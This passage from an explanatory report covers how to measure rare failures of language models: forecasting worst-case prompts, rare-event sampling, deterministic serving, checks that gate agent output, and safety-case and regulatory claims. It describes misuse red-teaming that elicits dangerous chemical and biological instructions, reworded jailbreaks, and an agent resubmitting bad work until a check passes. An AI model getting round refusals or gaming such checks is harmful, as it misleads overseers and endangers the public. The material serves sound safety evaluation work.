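Even with unlimited repeats of the 100 prompts, the standard error would not fall below 2.9 points. A tester who ran each prompt ten times and treated the 1,000 results as independent, forgetting that the repeats share prompts, would report a standard error of 1.6 points, half the true figure.

For a fixed number of runs, using new prompts measures the average failure probability at least as precisely as repeating the same ones. The two are equally precise only if every prompt has the same failure probability, which Larsen's results make unlikely. Repeats make more sense when new prompts are slow to create, such as agent scenarios that take someone days to build.

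Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the within-prompt variance. In a true-or-false test with the same even spread of probabilities, greedy decoding makes every prompt either always pass or always fail. The within-prompt variance disappears, but the between-prompt variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run of each prompt therefore stays the same, and repeats can no longer reduce it. Greedy decoding can also change the average score. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between one third and 1, the average is 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% with greedy decoding.

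If the model answers in a single token, the tester can read that token's probability directly, which removes the within-prompt variance without changing the temperature. This doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering.

Running each prompt several times can also reveal a very unreliable prompt that an average would hide. If one of 1,000 prompts fails half the time and the others never fail, the average failure rate is only 0.05%, and a test that runs each prompt once has a 50% chance of finding no failures. Running each prompt five times would have a 97% chance of exposing the bad one. If every prompt instead failed 0.05% of the time, the average would be the same, but the developer would have no particular prompt to investigate.

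The distinction also matters to users. If a prompt fails with probability p on each run, someone who sends it k times has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of at least one failure. A safety report should therefore give the failure rates of the worst prompts alongside the average.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

If a test has 1,000 prompts and a service will receive 100,000, the service will probably receive a prompt that is more likely to cause a failure than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how much more likely. Their method uses each prompt's probability of failure, which can be informative even if no run has failed. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 runs and one that fails once in a billion will almost certainly both pass a single run, but the first is stronger evidence that a larger set would contain prompts that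 fail often.

The method has four steps.

1. Draw test prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in use, and measure each one's failure probability. The direct way is to run each prompt many times. If the failure is one particular sentence, the researchers can instead multiply the probabilities of its tokens, which doesn't require any sampling.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
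3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share S of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at the top of many distributions.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

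Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically fails once in a million runs, and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000 runs. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third when the number of prompts grew tenfold. A straight line means the exponent shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460, for the worst prompt in 10,000, and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1 in 60, for the worst in 100,000.

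Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each prompt in use runs once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)$$

The chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to cause one. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure when each is run once is 63%.

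The main experiment tested whether models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 prompts intended to elicit the instructions. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual result. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before chat and safety training.

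The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 samples to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. The average error over all the forecasts for the worst prompt was about a factor of 50, so some must have been off by much more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

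Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or a revealing keyword, because that took little compute. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked whether they contained a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The keyword check could still have counted useless answers that contained the keyword and missed dangerous ones that didn't.

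Jones and colleagues list other limits. A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts are in the test, and the test may be too small to show how the most extreme prompts behave. They simulated deployments with at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test. They expect the method to work at larger scales but haven't checked, because that would take millions or billions of prompts. They also assumed that the prompts in use come from the same source as those in the test. That assumption fails if an attacker adapts to the model's answers or a company puts the model to a new use.

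### Measuring rare failures with fewer runs

A tester can also try to measure a small failure probability directly, but plain sampling soon becomes expensive. With n runs, the relative standard error of the estimate is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

If a failure happens once in 100,000 runs, a million runs will produce about ten failures, and the estimated failure rate will still have a relative standard error of about 32%. Most of those runs will produce answers that were never likely to fail.

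*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to shift effort toward answers that seem more likely to fail while the model is still writing them. The program starts many answers at once and pauses at regular intervals to group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then makes extra copies of answers in the groups more likely to fail and drops some answers from the crowded, harmless groups.

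Each partial answer has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the program replaces one answer of weight 0.01 with four copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.0025. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the finished answers that failed, so copying doesn't inflate it. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise, but Liu and colleagues prove that it is correct on average however the program groups the answers.

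In one test, a very small story-writing model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 runs. The best grouping used the model's internal activity early in the story and a toxicity score later, and it was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, and random grouping was worse still. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between estimates was larger than the failure probability.

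Liu and colleagues also tested two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on harmful requests. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the reference values, closer than those of two rival methods. But the failures weren't very rare, with rates from 0.25% to 3.8%. For the two more common failures, estimates from plain sampling with the same 1,024 runs would have varied by about as much.

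With this method, the tester can relabel old samples if the definition of a failure later becomes broader, because all the text comes from the original model. When the researchers widened their definition of toxic text, reused samples from the rival methods gave estimates about 60% too low. Weighted samples grouped by internal activity gave an estimate within about 2% of the reference value.

Reichherzer and colleagues instead make the failure more common, measure it there, and calculate back. They need two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. For every possible next token u, they compare the probabilities that the earlier model M and the later model N assign to it. They then reverse the change that training made and continue in the same direction:

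$$\ln p_\alpha(u) = \ln p_M(u) + \alpha\,[\ln p_M(u) - \ln p_N(u)] - \ln Z$$

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the safety-trained model, setting it to 0 gives the earlier model, and positive values give models that should fail more often than either.

In their main example, a model has to write code that compares two secret codes without revealing anything through the time it takes. Two thousand runs of each version usually produced no failures. At an α of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed, or 12%. The researchers can also use the token probabilities in those failed answers to work out how quickly the failure rate changes with α, and then extrapolate back to the original models. If the rate fell fivefold for each step of 1 in α, for instance, it would fall from 12% to about 1 in 58,000 over the 5.5 steps back to the safety-trained model.

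The line bends when nearly every answer fails, so the choice of α matters. The researchers choose α with a preliminary scan that measures how far the amplified model's output has moved from the original's. The scan doesn't require labeling answers as failures.

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. The largest misses were one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. Each labelled batch had 1,024 runs, while directly counting rates near 1 in 100,000 can take hundreds of thousands. The scan also needs a few thousand unlabelled runs, but these add little work if most of the effort goes into judging the answers. All the tests used fine-tuned versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on short pieces of code, so the reduction in labelled runs may not carry over to long conversations or agents.

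Researchers who compare estimation methods must also decide how to score their errors. Many methods sometimes return an estimate of exactly zero, which some common scoring formulas can't handle. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty for an estimate p when the true probability is q:

$$B(q,p) = \int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

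This is a proper scoring rule, so researchers get the best expected score by reporting their honest best estimate. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α (unrelated to the α above) sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. When α is 2, the low estimate gets nearly five times the penalty of the high one.

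Penalizing underestimates more heavily than overestimates can reverse the ranking of methods. Parulekar and Liu developed a method that estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing the path to it into more likely stages. For example, nine stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one is reached, give a probability of 1 in a billion. When both kinds of error were penalized equally, the method did better than an older one on two of three small models and about as well on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method did better because it tended to guess too high. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the older method.

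These experiments used greedy decoding on random inputs, so all the uncertainty came from the prompts. The events were single output tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Finding the true probabilities by plain sampling took about 4.3 billion inputs for each type of text, which was possible only because the models had just one to four layers. The new method avoids sampling on that scale, but Parulekar and Liu tested it only on these tiny models.

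All three methods require access to a model's internal activity or its full token probabilities. Developers and users of open models have this access, but customers of a hosted service generally don't, so they have to rely on plain sampling or on figures from the provider.

### The same limits in ordinary software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A deterministic program can still fail unpredictably because its inputs arrive unpredictably. Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applies the formula for repeated requests to such a program, but counts different inputs instead of repeats of one prompt. Making a model's output repeatable would therefore not remove the need for large tests.

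A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a period without failures implies about the future. For an observer with no other information, the chance that a system runs for a further time t after running cleanly for a time t₀ is

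$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To have the same confidence in the next billion hours, an observer would first have to see a billion hours without a failure. A target of one failure per billion hours can be reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

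Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing continues, because the common faults appear early and the remaining ones are rare. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testing a system about 12 times as long improved its average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

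Other evidence can raise confidence, but not enough to show that a system meets a one-in-a-billion failure requirement. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, a simple calculation that assumes no prior knowledge gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again. The remaining chance of failure, about 8%, is far too high. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long failure-free test improved the result only modestly.

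Developers can also try to get a very low failure rate by combining safeguards. If a model and a separate filter each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, both will miss the same request one time in a million, but only if their misses are independent. Requests that are hard for one may be hard for the other. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

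Even a long test might not reveal the problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, engineers test a system for 100 years without seeing two versions fail together. Assuming the versions fail independently, they calculate a failure rate of about 3 in 10 billion per hour, when the true rate is 1 in 10 million. Butler and Finelli warn against extrapolating from a feasible amount of testing to extremely low failure rates. The same caution applies to Jones and colleagues' forecasts beyond the range they could check.

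Language models are easier to test in one respect, because testers can send them thousands of separate requests at once without waiting for users. Butler and Finelli note that testing similarly takes much less time when a system receives few inputs and runs quickly. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 16 days.

Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, which may be affordable for short answers. For a complex agent, those runs would cost $15 million to $45 million at the prices Bhardwaj estimates. Bounding the rate at one in a billion would take 3 billion runs without a failure. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of about 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, so even that rate would allow two or three failures a day.

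Measurement can still be useful at more modest levels of reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all of them. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and Ashmore warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

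## What repeatable output restores and what it leaves open

Tests of language models need many runs because one run doesn't show what the next will do. An operator can make the same request always give the same text by having the server add numbers in a fixed order and take its random draws from a seed sent with each request. This brings back several practices from ordinary software, but a tester still has to try just as many different prompts and random draws.

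### Comparing, rerunning and auditing

When output is repeatable, exact comparison works again for a change that should have no effect. Suppose a team tidies up the code that assembles its prompts. Before the change, the team stores the answers to 500 requests, and afterwards it sends the same requests with the same seeds. If all 500 answers match, the new code made no difference to those requests. If one differs, the new code altered the model's input. One run of each request is enough, whereas detecting a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 79% takes about 25,600 runs of each version.

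A mismatch between new and stored answers doesn't show whether the answers got worse, and comparing them doesn't help test a change meant to alter them, such as a new instruction in the prompt. Upgrades also cause mismatches, because guarantees of repeatable output, such as the one in *CoRun*, cover only one combination of hardware and software. After an upgrade, an operator would have to replace the stored answers and compare pass rates to see whether the upgrade did any harm.

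*LLM-42* also mentions using repeatable output to find server bugs that appear only with certain batches. Such a bug is hard to tell apart from harmless rounding on an ordinary server, since both make the text depend on the batch. Rounding doesn't have this effect on a repeatable server, so any dependence on the batch is a bug.

Repeatable output also lets developers reproduce a failure on the first attempt. If a failure has a 5% chance of occurring in each run, they normally need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again, but with the full request and the seed they need only one. For an agent, its tools must also return the same results.

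Once the developer edits the prompt, the rerun is no longer exact, because the model is given different text and its output is in effect a new draw. If the failure probability is 5%, the rerun will still pass about 95% of the time after an edit that doesn't reduce that probability, so the developer still needs many draws to confirm a repair.

Repeatable output also lets an outsider check which model a provider served. An auditor with a copy of the model and the same hardware and software could rerun some of the provider's requests and compare the outputs. A mismatch would mean that the provider had used another model, perhaps a cheaper compressed one, or another serving configuration. If the provider substituted another model in 1% of requests, checking 299 random requests would have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution, provided the substitute's answers differed. Long answers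 are better evidence than short ones, because many models would answer "yes" to the same question.

The experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* suggest that such an audit might not need special kernels. Ordinary kernels gave identical results when the batch, hardware and software stayed the same, so a provider could record the details of each batch instead of changing kernels. But the check requires a copy of the model. A company that keeps its model secret would have to trust the auditor with one, and its ordinary customers couldn't do the check themselves.

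### One draw from many

A repeatable answer can be wrong every time, as with the leap-year function that gets 2000 wrong. A small change in the prompt's wording can still change the answer. Repeatable arithmetic would not prevent the unsafe answers that Zhou and colleagues got by rewording harmful prompts.

A fixed seed shows only one of the answers a model might give. Suppose a prompt produces a dangerous answer in 5% of draws, but the chosen seed happens to produce a refusal. A thousand tests with that seed provide no more evidence than one passing test, which is compatible with a failure probability as high as 95%. If the service uses a new seed for each request, one in 20 users who send this prompt will get the dangerous answer.

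If the service used the team's seed for everybody, nobody who sent exactly this prompt would get the dangerous answer, but other prompts could still fail. If 1,000 prompts each have a 5% failure probability, and their draws are effectively independent, one fixed seed will make about 50 of them fail every time and the rest never fail, so the overall failure rate is still 5%. An attacker could no longer get a new answer by resending a request, but could reword it. If each rewording also has a 5% chance of producing a dangerous answer, 20 rewordings give a 64% chance of getting at least one.

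A better test sends the prompt with 59 different seeds. It has a 95% chance of exposing the failure, which the team can then reproduce by reusing the seed that triggered it. This works because *CoRun*, like SGLang's deterministic mode, gives the same text for the same prompt and seed even at temperatures above zero. The team should also try new seeds before each release, because a prompt that developers have edited until it passes on the same 59 seeds may fail on others.

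### CoRun and LLM-42

Two systems from 2026 reduce the slowdown from making output repeatable by keeping the ordinary fast kernels. Most of these kernels change their method only when the shape of the batch changes. In a batch of a given shape, a request gets the same result at any position.

*CoRun*, from Nanjing University, Tencent and Peking University, keeps the shape constant. The server reads each prompt separately, so other prompts can't affect how it is processed. It then generates tokens for all active requests together and fills any empty places in the batch with dummy entries. Each request keeps its own random number sequence, even if it moves to another place in the batch.

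In one measurement, generating one token for each of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. Repeatable output with CoRun therefore took about 70% longer than ordinary output. The dummy entries should waste the most computation when few people are using the server.

*LLM-42*, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, lets the batch shape vary and checks the output afterwards. The server quickly generates a few dozen tokens, then runs them through the model again in a batch of fixed shape. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch and continues from there. The check is fast because a model can process existing tokens in parallel but must generate new ones one at a time. The user sees the text only after the check.

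This works well because mismatches are rare. The researchers sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again among other traffic. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but they soon had little in common after the first difference. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

LLM-42 does most of its extra work on requests that need repeatable output, so a tester could use the same server as ordinary users. But if those users receive unchecked output, their output comes from slightly different arithmetic than the tested output, so their failure rate may not exactly match the one measured in the test.

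### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines argue that engineers should find and remove the causes of numerical differences, and they reject the attitude that a model is random anyway as "defeatism". They worry that people who think this way will ignore a small discrepancy, or loosen the tolerance of a failing test, and miss a real bug.

Thinking Machines' best evidence that small differences matter comes from reinforcement learning. The usual method assumes that the software generating the model's answers and the software updating the model assign the same probability to each token. In practice, the probabilities differ slightly because the two programs do their arithmetic differently. When Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for this, its reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the two calculations matched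 to the last bit, but it also went smoothly with a standard statistical correction. The experiment therefore shows that tiny differences can make training fail, but not that removing them is the only remedy.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues the opposite, that deterministic inference hides both what a model can do and how it can fail. The paper distinguishes three goals. Bitwise determinism means identical output for identical requests. Distributional reproducibility means that repeated measurements give the same success and failure rates. Semantic stability means that an answer keeps its meaning when the wording of the request changes. The paper is right that a system can achieve bitwise determinism without the other two, as the fixed-seed example shows.

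Their experiments compare one greedy answer with several answers sampled at random.

| Task | Several samples count as | One greedy answer | Several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying reworded text (GPT-4o) | The majority answer of 10 | 75–84% of original accuracy kept | 87–93% kept |
| Summaries that must meet set requirements (Llama 3) | The best-scoring summary of 8 | 48% succeed | 64% succeed |
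| Mathematics and yes-or-no reasoning (Llama 3.1 8B) | Correct if any of 16 is correct | 62% correct | 73% correct |
| Harmful requests (Llama 3.1 8B) | Harmful if any of 8 is harmful | 6% harmful | 32% harmful |

In another test, on sentiment and sarcasm, most models did 8 to 22 percentage points better with a majority vote of 16 answers.

These figures are not reliable measurements. Joshi and colleagues describe the values in their reasoning table as simulated, refer to "our simulations" in the caption of the safety results, and label one graph of the sentiment and sarcasm results as a placeholder. Other numbers differ between the text and the table. For summaries, the best models gain 10 to 13 percentage points in the text, but 16 for Llama 3 and 19 for Mixtral-8×22B in the table.

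The comparisons would be weak evidence even with real data, because several attempts have an obvious advantage over one. Someone answering a yes-or-no question by coin toss would be right at least once in 16 attempts 99.998% of the time. In the summary test, the software picks the best of eight summaries using the same scores later used to judge whether it succeeded. One of those scores depends on a human-written summary that wouldn't exist in ordinary use.

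None of the experiments compares an ordinary server with a repeatable one. Joshi and colleagues treat greedy decoding as the deterministic inference that Thinking Machines advocates, but a repeatable server can also sample. With 16 seeds, it could produce 16 different answers for the same majority vote. A single random sample would also miss most rare failures, so the experiments test the effect of the number of samples.

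Rounding noise is also a poor way to find hidden failures. In the earlier example of a dangerous request, the dangerous token scored 2 points below the leading one. Rounding typically matters when the gap is closer to 0.125, so a greedy server would almost never choose the dangerous token, however much its batches varied. A tester has to sample to find this kind of failure.

The advice to run safety tests many times is still sound, and Larsen's 70,080 real answers support it much better. The two sides disagree less than the title of *Stochastic CHAOS* suggests. Joshi and colleagues call exact repeatability essential for regression testing and forensic analysis, and recommend fixed random seeds in evaluations. Thinking Machines wants to remove variation in the arithmetic but doesn't propose that evaluators stop sampling.

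One of Joshi and colleagues' warnings does apply to repeatable serving. If a service always gives the same answer to the same request, a prompt that gets past its safety training will work every time for anyone who copies it.

### Letting only checked results through

In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose letting the model's output vary and controlling what happens to it. They call their design a Deterministic Envelope and apply it to software development in regulated industries.

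1. The work starts from an approved state, such as a particular version of the code and its requirements.
2. Before the model runs, the team decides which properties of the result matter and what conditions they must meet. It also records the prompt, model version, settings and permissions.
3. The model works on a provisional copy and may take any route.
4. A check compares the result with the conditions. If the result passes, it becomes the new approved state. Otherwise the old state remains in force.
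5. The team keeps a record of the starting state, the run, the check and the outcome, so that an auditor can see why the result was accepted without running the model again.

Two results y and y′ count as equivalent if they agree on all the properties that matter, written π:

$$y \equiv y' \iff \pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

In one example, a coding agent has to make a payment service reject invalid bank account numbers with a specific error code. The agent must also keep the existing tests passing, add no unapproved library, and leave the acceptance tests unchanged. One run meets all these conditions. Another uses an unapproved library, so the check rejects it even though the code may work. A third produces different code with the same relevant properties, so the check accepts it as equivalent to the first.

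The check covers only what somebody thought to include. If the requirement doesn't mention account numbers typed in lowercase letters, one version that passes the check may allow them and another may reject them.

The check has to come before any irreversible action, such as sending a payment. Mandl and colleagues suggest different controls depending on how easy a result is to check and reverse.

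| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Can be reversed | Give the model wide freedom and accept results automatically | Accept results with spot checks or a later review |
| Can't be reversed | Allow little freedom and check strictly before the effect | Require human approval, or don't use a model |

Several coding products already have controls of this kind. According to the vendors' documentation in October 2026, Claude Code can intercept individual actions, and OpenAI's Codex works in a restricted area and needs approval for certain actions. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate branch of the code and can't approve or merge its own changes.

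Mandl and colleagues haven't tested their design, but a calculation shows how much a check could help. Suppose 20% of results are bad, and the check catches 95% of those and passes every good one. Out of 1,000 results, it accepts 800 good ones and 10 bad ones, so about 1.2% of accepted results are bad.

Unlimited retries would weaken that protection. If an agent can't do a task but keeps submitting bad results, each has a 5% chance of passing, and after 14 attempts the chance that at least one has passed is just over 50%. A team should therefore limit the attempts and record the rejected ones. If a second model does the check, its verdict may vary too, and Mandl and colleagues leave open when such a check is reliable enough.

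### What customers can control

Customers of the large commercial services can't rely on identical output. OpenAI never guaranteed identical output from a fixed seed, and Anthropic tells developers to leave out the sampling settings for Claude Fable 5.2. Someone who runs an open model has more control.

| Aim | Using a hosted service | Running an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same random draws | No dependable way | Send a seed with each request |
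| Keep the arithmetic the same | No control | Use a deterministic mode on fixed hardware and software |
| Keep the same model | Request a dated version, where available, until the provider retires it | Keep a copy of the weights |
| Measure a failure probability | Run the prompt many times | Run the prompt with many recorded seeds |
| Stop a bad result from taking effect | Check it first | Check it first |

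A customer of a hosted service can still give users fixed answers to common questions. Staff can approve each answer once, and the software can then return the stored text without calling the model.

When a task follows clear rules, the customer can have a model write an ordinary program in advance, test it, and run it without the model. Unit tests and structural coverage work on that program as they would on any other. Mandl and colleagues recommend considering this approach before using a model at run time. It wouldn't suit a task such as replying to complaints, where the software has to interpret text that nobody could foresee.

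## Safety standards and safety cases for systems whose output varies

Suppose a company reports that its new assistant refuses dangerous requests and passed all 500 tests. If the assistant were deterministic, this would at least mean that it handles those 500 inputs correctly. With a language model, whose output can vary, the results support only the narrower claim that it handled them correctly during testing, and the company has to give several more details before anyone can judge that claim.

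### Rewriting the claim

If the 500 prompts are unrelated and the testers ran each one once, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below 0.6%. If the 500 prompts are instead 50 prompts reworded ten ways each, the limit could be as high as 6%.

The judge's errors raise the limit further. Suppose the judge flags 90 of 100 answers that people agree are dangerous. Its true detection rate could still be as low as about 83%, which would raise the limit from 0.6% to 3/(0.83 × 500), or 0.72%. That figure depends on two estimates, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can claim it with only 90% confidence. The 100 answers should also resemble those in the test, because a judge that flags a complete recipe may miss partial help.

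The claim also has to specify the serving configuration, including any instructions the product gives the model, because these can change the failure rate considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 94.67% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmless without a system prompt. On claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The same weights therefore failed about 11 times as often without the system prompt (5.33% compared with 0.47%).

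A version that the evidence supports might read:

> In November 2026, testers drew 500 prompts at random from a pool of 20,000 English requests for help with weapons, drugs or fraud. They sent each prompt once, in a new conversation, to the model version used in the product, with the product's system prompt, sampling settings and content filter. The judge, which recognised 90 of 100 dangerous answers in a separate check, labelled none of the answers as dangerous. With 90% confidence, the assistant gives dangerous help in fewer than 0.75% of such runs. This result does not cover other languages, long conversations or deliberate attempts to get round the refusals. It no longer applies if the model, system prompt, settings, filter or serving software changes.

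If users send 20,000 such requests a year, this claim allows up to 150 dangerous answers. It also describes an average, so a few prompts could still be very unreliable.

### The claim as a short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The table breaks the company's argument into supporting claims. The last column shows where "all 500 tests passed" tacitly relied on the four assumptions of ordinary testing.

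| Supporting claim | Evidence | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The tested system is the one people use | A record of the model version, system prompt, settings and filter | 3: unchanged software keeps its output |
| The prompts resemble the dangerous requests people will send | The source of the pool, the random draw and a list of what the pool leaves out | 2: the program has a finite structure to test against |
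| Fewer than 0.75% of runs give dangerous help | No failures in 500 runs | 1: one run stands for all runs |
| The judge recognises most dangerous answers | 90 of 100 known cases | None of the four |
| The company will notice if the failure rate rises | The same prompts run every week, and a full retest after any known change | 3: changed output means changed software |
| Staff can investigate and stop a failure in use | Full logs and a tested way to switch the feature off | 4: engineers can make a failure happen again |

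The claims about the prompts and the judge would need evidence even if the model always gave the same answer to the same request.

The weekly check can miss large increases in the failure rate. Comparing 500 runs from one week with 500 from another gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to about 2.7%. The comparison would usually miss a doubling from 0.5% to 1%. Detecting that with the same 80% chance takes about 4,700 runs in each week.

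Before it sees the results, the company should also decide what failure rate it will accept. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises Anthropic on this point. Anthropic had teams attempt difficult biology tasks with Claude Mythos 5.2, and graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next risk threshold for biology, but asks what score would have crossed it.

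Developers already publish arguments in a similar form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, and lists the argument's limitations. One claim is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The headline claims use words such as "low" and "unlikely" instead of failure rates. This is understandable for catastrophes, because tests can't measure how often they happen, but it makes the claims harder to disprove.

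### The European Union's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, so it would probably cover the bank's loan agent. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

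"Those respects" are accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the article doesn't seem to require identical text. A loan agent could word its letters differently each time and still comply, but it might not comply if its accuracy fell after an update, even if it always gave the same answer to the same application.

The article is less clear about an agent that approves the same application in nine runs out of ten. The agent's average accuracy may be steady, but the applicant's result depends partly on luck. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, which explains the article's purpose, doesn't settle the question. It repeats the requirement for consistency and ties the required level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

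According to an online edition of the Act, Article 15 becomes binding on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The article doesn't specify how many times to run a test, and it leaves methods of measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage.

Technical standards will probably supply more detail. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, points companies to a draft European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. AESIA's own guide is not legally binding.

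Article 55, which already applies, covers a different group, the providers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't mention variation between runs or specify how many runs are enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in both articles.

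### Guidance from NIST and other bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two non-binding documents on evaluating language models in early 2026. The first, NIST AI 800-2, is a draft set of practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST took comments on the draft until March 31, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged the agency to consider research on how reliable agents are. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft about assessing AI, including comments from businesses that use evaluation reports to decide what to buy.

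The second document, NIST AI 800-3, deals directly with uncertainty. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend a type of statistical model called a generalized linear mixed model, which separates differences between language models from differences between test questions. In a simple version, the probability p that model i answers prompt j correctly is given by

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i + b_j$$

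Here a_i measures how good the model is, and b_j measures how easy the prompt is. The values of b_j follow a bell curve, and the analysis estimates its width from the test results.

The same formula could describe refusals. If a is 5 and the standard deviation of b is 2, the model fails on a typical prompt in 0.7% of runs. On a prompt two standard deviations harder, the right-hand side falls from 5 to 1, and the model fails in 27% of runs. A report using this method could show how widely prompts differ as well as the average.

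NIST demonstrated the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. It would be harder to apply to the company's 500 passes. With no failures, the data contain almost no information about how much the prompts differ, so the answer would depend on the analyst's prior assumptions.

In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published its own best practices for evaluations. They don't cover refusal testing or how to interpret results, so they give little direct help with a claim about refusals. They also leave most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents, including NIST's draft.

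The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised repeatability in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, written for a November 2024 meeting of its outside advisers. The paper placed no duties on manufacturers.

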